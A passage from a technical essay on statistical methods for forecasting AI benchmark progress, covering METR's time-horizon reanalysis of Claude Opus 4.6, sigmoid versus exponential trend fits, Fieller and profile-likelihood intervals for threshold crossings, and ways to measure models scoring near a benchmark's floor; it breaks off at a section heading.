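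Both runs then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run followed the straight line more closely. The run with added coding problems began to level off, and the logistic curve predicted its later average score better. The better law therefore differed between two runs with the same starting model and almost the same training data, and the fits to the first 200 steps did not indicate which law would suit each run. Predictions for individual coding and planning tests were less reliable under either law.

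### METR's reanalysis of Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR refitted its time-horizon curves to see how much the results depended on its modeling choices. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The task suite had grown to about 230 tasks, but none took people more than 30 hours. Few tasks were therefore hard enough to show where the model starts to fail, so the horizon estimate relied on the assumed shape of the curve.

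METR's logistic curve doesn't account for models occasionally failing very short tasks. To measure the effect of these failures, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

This happens for the same reason that a single blink halved the fitted slope for Wichmann and Hill's imaginary observer. A curve with the horizons from the altered data predicts about 99.7% success on one-minute tasks, while the flatter curve fitted to the real data predicts about 98%. Compared with the steeper curve, the flatter curve falls to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer task length. Only Opus 4.6 lost much of its 50% horizon in this test, probably because its horizon was closest to the length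 of the suite's longest tasks.

METR tried about ten alternatives:

- Three kept the logistic function. One capped success at 99.5%, one also let repeated attempts at a task share a success rate, and one gave every model the same slope.
- Two replaced it, with a Cauchy curve or a Weibull survival curve, which treats failure at a task like a death. (Read in the direction of increasing ability, a Weibull survival curve has the Gompertz shape.)
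- Two minimised squared error instead of maximising the likelihood, which reduces the influence of surprising failures.
- The rest used no fixed formula and smoothed the success rates in various ways.

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factof about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon varied by a factor of about 2. Most other models' horizons varied less. The alternatives mostly shortened recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and lengthened their 80% horizons, by up to 100%.

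The regularization error, which METR had corrected earlier that month, had also flattened the curves, because the software subtracted a penalty for steep slopes from the log-likelihood. When a flatter curve is fitted to the same tasks, it crosses 50% farther away from them. This made the horizons too long for strong models, which succeed at most tasks, and tended to make them too short for weak models, which fail most tasks.

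METR also checked how well each method predicted results it had not seen. It left out one family of related tasks at a time, refitted the curve for each AI model, and predicted that model's success on the missing family. The logistic curve with a common slope did best by both squared error and likelihood. METR had first tried pulling the slopes partway towards their average, and the predictions kept improving until all the slopes were equal. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. This supports the shared slopes of the previous section, at least for different models on one set of tasks. A common slope also lowers the headline figure, Opus 4.6's horizon, from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes. But the missing families contained no tasks longer than 30 hours either, so the check is weakest for very long tasks, where the curves differ most.

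Some of the disagreement between methods may come from errors in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. For lengths that researchers had to estimate because nobody had completed the task, the factor is 4. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate") to estimate how this noise affects the horizon. It added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extended that trend back to zero noise.

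| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 50%, noise-adjusted | 80% horizon | 80%, noise-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic, common slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull survival | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |

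(Most of the unadjusted figures are worked back from METR's percentage changes and are approximate.)

After the adjustment, the four 50% horizons are within about 15% of each other. The common-slope estimate changes least and was already close to the adjusted values. This favours the common slope, but the adjustment is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as the data probably already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. A simpler correction, which capped all task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10–15%.

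METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the shape of the curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done much better than its predecessor. METR's confidence intervals already account for the choice of tasks and often extend by a factor of two in both directions. Most of the alternative curves give estimates within those intervals.

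### Has the time horizon passed its inflection?

The shape of the curve matters again when forecasters plot time horizons against release dates. Forecasters can estimate the ceiling on accuracy by checking the questions, but time horizons have no such ceiling, so fitting a sigmoid to them requires estimating the ceiling from the trend itself.

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, which is equivalent to fitting an exponential to the horizons themselves, and got an R² of at least 0.96. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the horizons poorly. They decided against curves with more parameters because they had only 12 frontier models. Like Sandberg and colleagues, they distrusted forecasts from the early part of a sigmoid, noting that without signs of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict" when or whether a plateau will come.

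Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a plateau is just as plausible. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

h = γ · s(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth was already slowing when they wrote. They present this as a rebuttal of METR, which they say had found inflection points far in the future. (Kwa and colleagues' discussion of alternative curves makes no such claim, though Ge and colleagues may have been citing an earlier version.)

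They also give a reason to expect a slowdown. They think progress in basic language models levelled off, and that training models to reason step by step then kept the horizons growing. They model the horizon as a product of two sigmoids, one for each technology. While both technologies are in their early stages, the product grows exponentially. The growth rate falls as each one matures, and growth stops after the last one unless a new technology arrives. The model puts the inflection for basic capability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. They leave it to experts in the field to judge whether another breakthrough will follow.

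The June 2025 date depends heavily on how they measured error. Their sigmoid minimises squared error in the horizon itself, while METR's line minimises squared error in its logarithm. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds. A curve that gave it ten minutes would be wrong by a factor of 300, but in raw time the error would be no larger than giving o3 120 minutes instead of 110. The last few models therefore determine almost the whole fit, and the six years of steady doubling before them have little effect on it.

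A 25% error in one measurement can make a logistic fit predict a plateau. Suppose three models released seven months apart have horizons of 40, 80 and 160 minutes. The horizon doubles each time, so a logistic curve can match all three only if its ceiling is infinitely high. If the last horizon is 120 minutes instead, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 160 minutes and its inflection at the second model passes exactly through all three. The forecast for a fourth model, seven months later, is then 144 minutes instead of 320. METR's intervals are much wider than 25%.

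Those intervals span roughly a constant factor rather than a constant number of minutes, so the logarithm is the better scale for least squares. Epoch AI also takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before fitting trends. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but they measure the error in raw time, and only their sigmoid was fitted to minimise that error. They concede that the comparison is unfair for this reason and because they tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them. Their sigmoid also has one more parameter than the exponential.

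Better statistics might not have settled which shape to use. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits the horizons and their trend in one Bayesian model and tries several shapes for the trend. These shapes give similar estimates for the past and predict left-out data almost equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

Later measurements gave much clearer evidence. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection. o3 was released seven weeks before the sigmoid's inflection on 6 June 2025 and had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so the ceiling was probably around three or four hours. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. METR had enlarged its task suite by then, so the comparison is not exact. But even the lowest noise-adjusted figure METR reports for private tasks alone, 5 hours 9 minutes, is above that ceiling.

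The measurement was also well above the original exponential. Doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes would have given about five and a half hours by March 2026. A note on the limitations of time horizons by one of Kwa's co-authors or Kwa himself, published by METR (2026) in January, put the growth at about sixfold in nine months, where a seven-month doubling would give a factor of 2.4. (The same note warns that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.)

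The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts Ge and colleagues first in a list of premature predictions that growth would level off, ahead of years of forecasts for solar power. This is a little harsh, because they called continued exponential growth plausible and said they were not attempting a rigorous forecast. *Position*, the version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, has a bolder title, which states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Its abstract still gives the aim as showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

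Their two-part model is harder to judge than the simple sigmoid. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and only then level off, so we can't use a measurement from March to distinguish between the two. Opus 4.6's 12-hour result was higher than both projections.

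## Putting an interval on the threshold crossing

A forecaster can use a fitted curve to estimate the score expected at a given amount of compute, or the compute at which the curve reaches a given score. The second estimate can be far less certain than the first. If the four invented models score exactly what the true curve predicts, the 95% interval for expected accuracy at 10^26 FLOP runs from 28% to 97%. This is very wide, but accuracy must stay between the floor and the ceiling, while the crossing point has no such limits. The forecaster finds the crossing by dividing by the slope, so if the slope could be close to zero, the crossing could be almost anywhere.

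### The delta method

The usual way to get an error bar for a calculated quantity is the delta method, which treats small errors in the inputs as having proportional effects on the output. On the z scale the fitted curve is a straight line, z = z̄ + b(x − x̄). Here x̄ is the average position of the models, weighted by their information, and z̄ is the height of the line at that point. Measuring from x̄ is convenient because errors in z̄ and b are then approximately independent. A threshold corresponds to a height L = ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 1.01 for 80% on the invented benchmark, so the line reaches it at

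x* = x̄ + (L − z̄)/b.

An error of δ in z̄ moves the crossing by −δ/b. An error of δ in b moves it by −δ(x* − x̄)/b, which grows with the distance to the crossing. Squaring these effects, multiplying by the variances of z̄ and b, and adding the results gives

Var(x*) ≈ [1/W + (x* − x̄)²/S]/b²,

where W = Σw_i is the total weight of the scores and S = Σw_i(x_i − x̄)² measures how widely the informative models are spread.

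For the four invented models, W is 11.4, S is 0.38 and x̄ is 24.97. The standard error of the crossing is 1.26 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 18 in compute. Nearly 99% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the slope.

The resulting 95% interval is 26.51 ± 2.46, or 1.1 × 10^24 to 9.3 × 10^28 FLOP. The lower end can't be right, because the developers have already trained models at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and those scored 26% and 34%. The delta method makes the interval symmetric around the estimate, but underestimating the slope moves the crossing much further than overestimating it by the same amount.

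### Fieller's interval

In the 1940s the statistician E. C. Fieller found a way to handle ratios without this approximation. The method tests every candidate crossing point θ in turn. If θ is the true crossing, the line has height L there, so the estimated height should differ from L only by chance. The variance of the estimated height at θ is 1/W + (θ − x̄)²/S. The interval therefore contains every θ for which

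[L − z̄ − b(θ − x̄)]² ≤ c²[1/W + (θ − x̄)²/S],

with c = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Hirschberg describes a graphical version of the same test: draw the line with its confidence band, and see where the band crosses the target height.

Moving everything to one side gives a quadratic in θ with leading coefficient b² − c²/S. Since the standard error of the slope is 1/√S, this coefficient is positive only if the slope is more than c standard errors from zero. If it is positive, the interval has two ends, and otherwise it is unbounded. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, distinguishes two unbounded cases. In one, the data exclude only a middle stretch of values, and in the other they exclude nothing.

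The slope in the invented example is only 1.23 standard errors from zero, so the 95% interval is unbounded. It excludes only the values between 22.38 and 25.54 in log10 FLOP. Values below 22.38 correspond to curves on which accuracy falls as compute rises, and a forecaster can reasonably discard those. That leaves a lower limit of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP and no upper limit. The upper edge of the band reaches 80% at that lower limit, and the lower edge never reaches 80%.

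The interval is bounded at any confidence level below about 78%, and the 50% interval runs from 9 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP.

The table compares the two methods on several sets of scores, all of which lie exactly on the true curve. The last row uses an open-ended version of the benchmark with the same slope and midpoint.

| Data | Standard error of x* | 95% delta interval (FLOP) | 95% Fieller interval (FLOP) |
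|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, 400 questions | 1.26 | 1.1 × 10^24 to 9.3 × 10^28 | above 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Four models, 800 questions | 0.89 | 5.8 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^28 | above 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Four models, 1,600 questions | 0.63 | 1.9 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^27 | 6.5 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^32 |
| Four models and a fifth at 10^26 FLOP, 400 questions | 0.12 | 1.9 × 10^26 to 5.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 to 6.7 × 10^26 |
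| Four models, 400 open-ended questions | 0.27 | 9.4 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^27 |

Doubling the number of questions leaves the interval unbounded. It takes just over 1,000 questions to get an upper limit at all, and with 1,600 the limit is still about thirty million times the compute of the largest model. A single model at the midpoint does far more. (The open-ended row refers to the same crossing point, 26.51, where expected accuracy on that version is 73%. For a raw score of 80%, the standard error would be 0.30.)

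The standard error of 0.12 accounts only for chance variation from the questions. Including the scatter assumed earlier between models with the same compute, a factor of 1.8, raises it to 0.38. For the original four models, the same scatter raises the standard error from 1.26 to 1.44.

Franz cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang showing that, for a ratio whose denominator can be close to zero, any method that always returns a bounded interval can miss the true value far more often than its stated confidence level allows. An unbounded interval therefore doesn't mean that the method has failed. Publishing a forecast only when Fieller's interval is finite also lowers coverage. The unbounded intervals contain the true value and count towards the 95%, so the finite ones alone can have much lower coverage.

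### Profile likelihood

Fieller's method still assumes that the estimates of slope and height follow a bell curve. The profile likelihood drops this assumption. For each candidate crossing point, the forecaster fixes x* and adjusts the slope to make the observed scores as probable as possible. The 95% interval contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. (The number is half of 3.84, the square of 1.96.)

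On the four invented scores, this gives an interval from just above 10^25 to about 10^31.6 FLOP, which differs from Fieller's at both ends. At the lower end, a nearly vertical curve that begins to rise just before 10^25 FLOP fits almost as well as the true one, whereas a bell curve around a slope of 2 makes such steep slopes very unlikely. At the upper end, the profile likelihood does set a limit. A slope of zero would mean that all four models have the same expected score, about 110 correct answers, but the largest model got 136. The standard error of 1.62 doesn't reflect this because it describes the fit near a slope of 2, where the weakest models provide almost no information. On a much shallower curve, those models would have scored noticeably above chance, so their scores at the floor are evidence against it. The upper limit therefore depends heavily on the assumptions that the floor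 is exactly 25% and that the curve is logistic, and the interval is still more than six orders of magnitude wide.

Simulations of other problems also favour the profile likelihood over the delta method. In *What Did Fisher Mean by An Estimate?* (2008), 95% profile intervals for a quantity derived from a gamma distribution contained the true value in 93.8% of 10,000 samples, compared with 83.7% for delta intervals. *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation* compared the methods on a ratio from genetics, where likelihood-based and Fieller intervals had coverage close to 95%. The delta method's coverage was too high or too low in most situations, and its intervals missed the true value mostly on one side. The profile interval also gives the same answer whether the forecaster works in FLOP or in its logarithm.

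Doctors who look for an effective dose face the same choice of method. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Effective doses of propofol and oliceridine fumarate for painless hysteroscopy*, gave 28 women a sedative and fitted a probit curve to whether it was sufficient. They lowered the dose after each success and raised it after each failure, which kept most doses near the midpoint and left the slope poorly determined. Their estimate of the dose that works for 95% of patients was 2.22 mg/kg, with three different intervals:

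| Method | 95% interval (mg/kg) |
|---|---|
| Delta | 1.84 to 2.61 |
| Fieller | 2.02 to 8.31 |
| Profile likelihood | 2.02 to 2.80 |

Fieller's interval is so wide because the slope was barely distinguishable from zero. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the delta interval, but its lower end is almost the same as their estimate of the dose that works for half of patients, 1.82 mg/kg. The profile interval seems a better choice here.

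Computing a profile takes more care than computing a standard error. *An algorithm for computing profile likelihood based pointwise confidence intervals* simulated four-parameter logistic curves and found that the calculation failed to converge more often with 20 subjects per dose than with 50 or more. The remedy was a crude search over many candidate values, which is easy enough when the curve has only a slope and a midpoint to estimate.

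### Posteriors and the bootstrap

A Bayesian posterior combines the likelihood with a prior. The forecaster draws many pairs of slope and midpoint from the posterior, calculates where each pair's curve crosses the threshold, and takes an interval from the results. A draw whose curve never reaches the threshold counts as no crossing.

The four invented scores give a valid posterior only with a proper prior on the slope. As the slope increases, their likelihood levels off instead of falling to zero, so a flat prior would give vertical curves infinitely more weight than all others. With the earlier prior on the slope (2, with a standard error of 0.5), the 95% posterior interval runs from about 9 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP. This looks much better than the profile interval, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the prior. A forecaster should also show the result for at least one other plausible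 prior.

The bootstrap refits the curve many times instead of using a formula, and the sources of variation it captures depend on what the forecaster resamples. *Point and interval estimation of the target dose using weighted regression modelling* (2020) describes two versions for drug trials. The non-parametric version draws patients with replacement within each dose group, and the parametric version simulates new results from the fitted curve. On a benchmark, a single model's answers correspond to a dose group, so resampling within groups means resampling questions. This captures question-sampling noise but treats the models as fixed. Each resample should use the same questions for every model, since the real models all took the same test. Resampling models captures the scatter between them. Resampling both questions and models captures both kinds of variation, if there are enough questions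 and models.

Four models are too few to resample. When the forecaster draws four models with replacement, the one at 10^25 FLOP is missing from 32% of the resamples, which leaves only models near the floor. Only 43% contain both of the two largest models. Resampling questions produces the infinite slopes described earlier, which put the estimated crossing just above 10^25 FLOP. And if every model scores exactly zero on an open-ended benchmark, the bootstrap interval has zero width, as it does for a single score of zero.

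Drawing more resamples doesn't solve these problems. Franz notes that ordinary bootstrap intervals for ratios are always bounded, so the theorem about missing coverage applies to them too. Hwang's version avoids this by bootstrapping the test statistic in Fieller's method instead of the ratio. Software can also hide the problem by discarding fits that fail to converge or never reach the threshold, so the forecaster should keep and count those fits.

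METR has far more data for each of its time horizons. Its bootstrap resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, this gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of METR's lead researchers wrote in a note that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval is wider above the estimate than below it, as expected for a model near the top of the task suite. It does not account for errors in the recorded task lengths or for the choice of curve. Because different models attempt the same tasks, comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

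### From compute to dates

To turn a crossing in compute into a date, the forecaster needs a growth rate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or by 0.7 orders of magnitude. If the invented developers keep to that pace, the waiting time from their largest model at x₀ is

t = (x* − x₀)/r,

where r is the rate in orders of magnitude per year. The crossing is 1.51 orders of magnitude away, so t is about 2.2 years. The standard error of 1.26 becomes 1.8 years. Fieller's lower limit comes nine months after the largest model, and the upper end of the profile interval more than nine years after it.

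The growth rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.054 on r. By the delta method,

Var(t) ≈ [Var(x*) + t² Var(r)]/r².

The second term adds an error of about 8% of the waiting time, or two months in this case. That makes almost no difference next to 1.8 years. With the open-ended benchmark, it raises the standard error from 4.7 to 5.1 months.

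That interval reflects Epoch AI's uncertainty about the past rate, but the rate could change. Part of the past growth came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because developers who start later can use better chips and algorithms. If training time stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and the wait would rise from 2.2 to 2.7 years.

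The same analysis shows how to combine two uncertain trends without the delta method. Epoch AI fitted the trend in training time to bootstrap samples of 38 models and separately simulated the longest worthwhile run. It then repeatedly drew one result from each set and calculated when the two would meet. The median date was May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. That interval is about four years wide, even though the estimated growth rate of 1.3 to 1.5 times a year had seemed precise.

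Growth could slow further. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that top developers have been expanding faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, which they can't keep doing once they use a large share of it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that longer lead times for each new project will slow investment. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the crossing in the invented example would take 3.8 years. A forecaster who uses only the interval of fourfold to sixfold growth gives such a slowdown almost no weight.

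### When several curves fit

None of these intervals allows for the curve having the wrong shape. In the earlier five-shape example, the four curves other than the Cauchy fitted the same two scores exactly but crossed 80% at points spanning nearly four years of compute growth. The simplest honest way to show this uncertainty is to report a separate interval for each shape.

A forecaster who needs a single answer can assign each shape a weight. If shape k has weight v_k and gives a probability P_k(x) of crossing by x, the combined probability is Σ v_k P_k(x). Averaging the crossing points or their interval endpoints would be a mistake because it leaves out the disagreement between shapes.

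The Bayesian reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows how large this disagreement can be. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty. Here the test takers are AI models and the questions are tasks. A task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time it takes people, and a model's ability depends on its release date, both with random variation. The reanalysis fits four trends for ability: linear (meaning exponential growth in the horizon), quadratic, a power law, and an S-curve that levels off.

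All four fit the data about equally well. Their average squared errors in predicting success were all 0.067 to three decimal places, and a standard measure of how well they predict left-out data differed by at most about six points. But their forecasts for 50% horizons were very different.

| Trend | One-month horizon: mean and 95% interval | 125-year horizon: mean and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
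| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Levelling off | almost never crosses | almost never crosses |

The linear trend's interval for the date of crossing the 125-year threshold is only about two and a half years wide, and the quadratic trend's mean date lies well outside it. The post acknowledges that these intervals are too narrow because it treats the human task times as exactly known.

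One of the METR staff who replied in the comments objected that METR has data going back to 2019, and expected the linear trend and a slightly faster power law to fit the whole period best. The post's author then added the older models. The differences in fit remained small, at about three points, but the older data revealed a kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fit well. Korenblit, a data science student, later fitted a trend with a bend in early 2024. He compared it with the straight line using Bayesian stacking, which weights the models so that their mixture best predicts left-out data. The bent line received 64% of the weight, which he called "a lean, not a clear win". These weights measure how well each trend describes past models, so they can't establish which trend will continue.

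A second dispute concerned the 80% horizon. The post distinguishes success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from success on a random task of that length. The random-task horizon is much shorter because some tasks are far harder for AI than their length suggests, which lowers average success. The author had assumed that METR reports the typical version. METR replied that it fits its curves to all tasks of each length, so they come closer to the random-task version, and the author accepted that the original description was wrong. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

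Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian model. Like the reanalysis, it used the random-task definition, but its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's, while those in the reanalysis were a fraction of METR's. He suspected that errors in estimated task lengths were showing up in the reanalysis as real differences in difficulty. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them.

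This disagreement of a factor of ten or more has a limited effect on the dates, because it shifts the whole trend without changing its growth rate. The post gives an example that puts half the weight on the quadratic trend and half on the power law, with the threshold set at a 125-year horizon at 80% success. The mean date is June 2030 for typical tasks and April 2031 for random ones. The weights matter at least as much. The example puts no weight on the trend that levels off, and any weight on it would leave the mean date undefined, because that trend never crosses the threshold.

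Forecasts that depend on growth speeding up can be even more sensitive. METR's note on limitations describes a timelines model by the AI Futures group in which one parameter controls how quickly growth accelerates. Changing that parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

### Probabilities instead of a date

A forecast can include all of these uncertainties by giving the probability of crossing by each of several dates, along with the probability of no crossing. The table gives these probabilities for the invented benchmark, using the slope prior from above. The last column assumes that the forecaster puts 70% probability on fivefold annual growth in compute and 30% on 2.5-fold growth, and 10% on faulty questions keeping the ceiling below 80%.

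| Years after the largest model | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Weighted, with a 10% chance of a low ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | under 1% | 25% |
| 3 | 88% | 18% | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 60% | 78% |
| 5 | 99% | 85% | 85% |
| Ever | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The fitted curve gave a single estimate of 2.2 years until the crossing. A safety team that planned around that estimate alone would not know that the forecaster sees a 25% chance of a crossing within two years and a 15% chance of none within five. The weights are judgements, and publishing them lets a reader who expects slower growth in compute recalculate the last column.

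Forecasters also have to define the crossing. Some statistical software reports relative effective doses, which measure the threshold as a fraction of the climb from floor to ceiling. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* explains that absolute levels are usually more relevant when the outcome is success or failure. On the invented benchmark, 80% of the climb is a raw score of 85%, and reaching that score takes about one and a half times as much compute as reaching a raw score of 80%. The date when expected accuracy reaches the threshold can also differ from the date when a model first scores above it, because the best of several models may score above it early by luck.

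## Getting usable measurements from models at the floor or ceiling

When every model scores near the floor, a forecaster can measure something other than accuracy on the original test, such as how close each model came to the right answer, how often it succeeds in a thousand attempts, or how well it does on an easier version of the questions. These measurements still show differences between models when accuracy barely changes. The forecaster then has to convert them back into accuracy on the original test, and every method requires an assumption about how the two are related.

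### The probability of the correct answer

A language model gives each option in a multiple-choice question a probability, so the forecaster can record the probability of the correct option instead of whether the model ranked it first. If that probability rises from 15% to 24% while a wrong option stays ahead, the model has improved even though it still gets the question wrong. Recording the probabilities takes almost no extra work if the forecaster has access to them. The oldest example of this method that van Adrichem and colleagues cite is a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo.

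Accuracy depends on whether the correct option gets more probability than every wrong option. Suppose one model gives the correct option 40% probability on every question and one of the wrong options 45%. Another model gives the correct option 31% and each of three wrong options 23%. The first model has the higher average probability on the correct option but an accuracy of zero, while the second answers every question correctly.

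For written answers, the equivalent measure is log loss, which measures how improbable a correct worked solution is under the model. Van Adrichem and colleagues used it to rank seven models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They compared this ranking with the true order, known from 4,096 attempts per problem, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On AIME, τ was 0.33. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions, it was −0.05 for another seven models, slightly worse than chance. This is a severe test because the models in each set were so close together, but it shows that a smooth measure isn't necessarily relevant.

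### Forecasting the loss first

A two-step fit predicts the loss from compute and then accuracy from the loss. The 2024 work on model ladders described earlier took this route. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried it on the Delphi models, with loss measured in bits per byte of a worked solution. With x as the base-10 logarithm of compute, their equations are

loss = L∞ + K · 10^(−αx) and accuracy = s(b₁ · loss + b₀).

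The first equation describes a loss that falls smoothly towards a limit L∞, and even models at the floor help to fit it. The second still needs some models that score above the floor. When the researchers fitted both equations to the small Delphi models alone, the second had only near-zero scores to fit, so it predicted almost zero for the largest model too, an error of 16 to 24 percentage points.

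Adding eleven stronger models from other developers fixed the second step, though a developer training the world's most capable model would have no stronger models to add. Even then, far-ahead forecasts were poor because small errors in the predicted loss became large errors in accuracy. If accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% while the loss falls by 0.1 bits, an error of 0.02 bits at the midpoint changes the predicted accuracy by 21 percentage points.

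The first step can also fail. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that loss followed size much less cleanly in four families of post-trained models (models trained further after learning to predict text) than in Delphi. In three of the four, the estimate of L∞ fell to zero, the lowest value the fit allowed, which means the data couldn't determine it.

### Sampling until something succeeds

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on it, but a patient tester can find the success. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

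pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts (p = 0.1%), its pass@1000 is 63%. In a 2024 paper that van Adrichem and colleagues cite, Hu and colleagues sampled each problem until the model succeeded. The number of attempts this takes grows quickly as p falls. Estimating p to within about a third takes around ten successes, or about 10,000 attempts when p = 0.1%.

The benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions, and this average can mislead forecasters. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 questions on any attempt, while another always solves the same question and never any other. Both have an expected accuracy of 1%. With 100 attempts per question, the first would be expected to solve about 63% of the questions, and the second would still solve 1%. A forecaster who used pass@100 would consider the first model far more capable, although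 their expected single-attempt accuracy, the target score, is the same.

The order of real models can change in the same way. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that pass@k ranked the seven weak models in the same order as accuracy on AIME up to k = 50, but on HLE the agreement between the two rankings fell from 0.62 at k = 5 to 0.05 at k = 50. Pass@k is also useless on multiple-choice tests, because ten random guesses among four options include the right answer 94% of the time.

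### Training on the task

Fine-tuning means giving an already trained model further training on a particular kind of problem. Small models that score zero may start to succeed after seeing enough examples. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned each model in a family on several amounts of task data and fitted a law that predicts accuracy from the amount used. The forecaster then uses the law to predict accuracy with no task data.

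This works if extra examples and extra compute help for the same reasons, but they may not. A small model might learn the answer format or a shortcut from the examples, while a larger model without fine-tuning would have to solve the problems properly. The method also needs a separate training run for each combination of model and amount of data, and the examples must not overlap with the test. Using it on a cyberattack benchmark would mean training models to carry out cyberattacks.

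### Giving hints

Hinting keeps accuracy as the score and makes the questions easier by a controlled amount. Van Adrichem and colleagues define a hint level H, where H = 0 is the original benchmark, and test three kinds of hint:

- *Truncation* puts the beginning of a worked solution into the prompt. H is the share of the solution that the model sees.
- *Masking* shows the whole solution with randomly chosen words blanked out. H is the share of words left visible.
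- *Logit mixing* uses a stronger model as a teacher. A language model chooses each word by giving every candidate a score, called a logit. This method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test. At H = 0 the model writes alone, and at very high H the teacher in effect does all the writing.

For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solutions so that a model couldn't simply copy it. They then fitted one law to every model and hint level together:

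accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · s(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

C is the logarithm of compute or of the number of parameters, A is the ceiling, and L is the lower end of the S-curve. Accuracy stays flat at F until the curve rises above it. The key assumption is that scale and hints combine as the sum β₁C + β₂H. One unit of hint then has the same effect as β₂/β₁ units of scale for every model, so a hint shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope. After fitting the law to small models, the forecaster sets H to zero and C to the large model's value.

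Suppose a hint on the invented benchmark raises scores as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would. The four models' expected scores would rise from 25.0%, 25.2%, 26.3% and 33.9% to 26.3%, 33.9%, 62.5% and 91.1%, which is enough to estimate the slope of the hinted curve well. If the original curve has the same slope, the standard error of the 80% crossing falls from 1.26 orders of magnitude to 0.19, or from a factor of 18 in compute to a factor of 1.6. These figures leave out between-model scatter. If the hint changes the slope, the forecast is biased in the same way as one that uses a wrong slope from another benchmark.

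### How well hinted forecasts did

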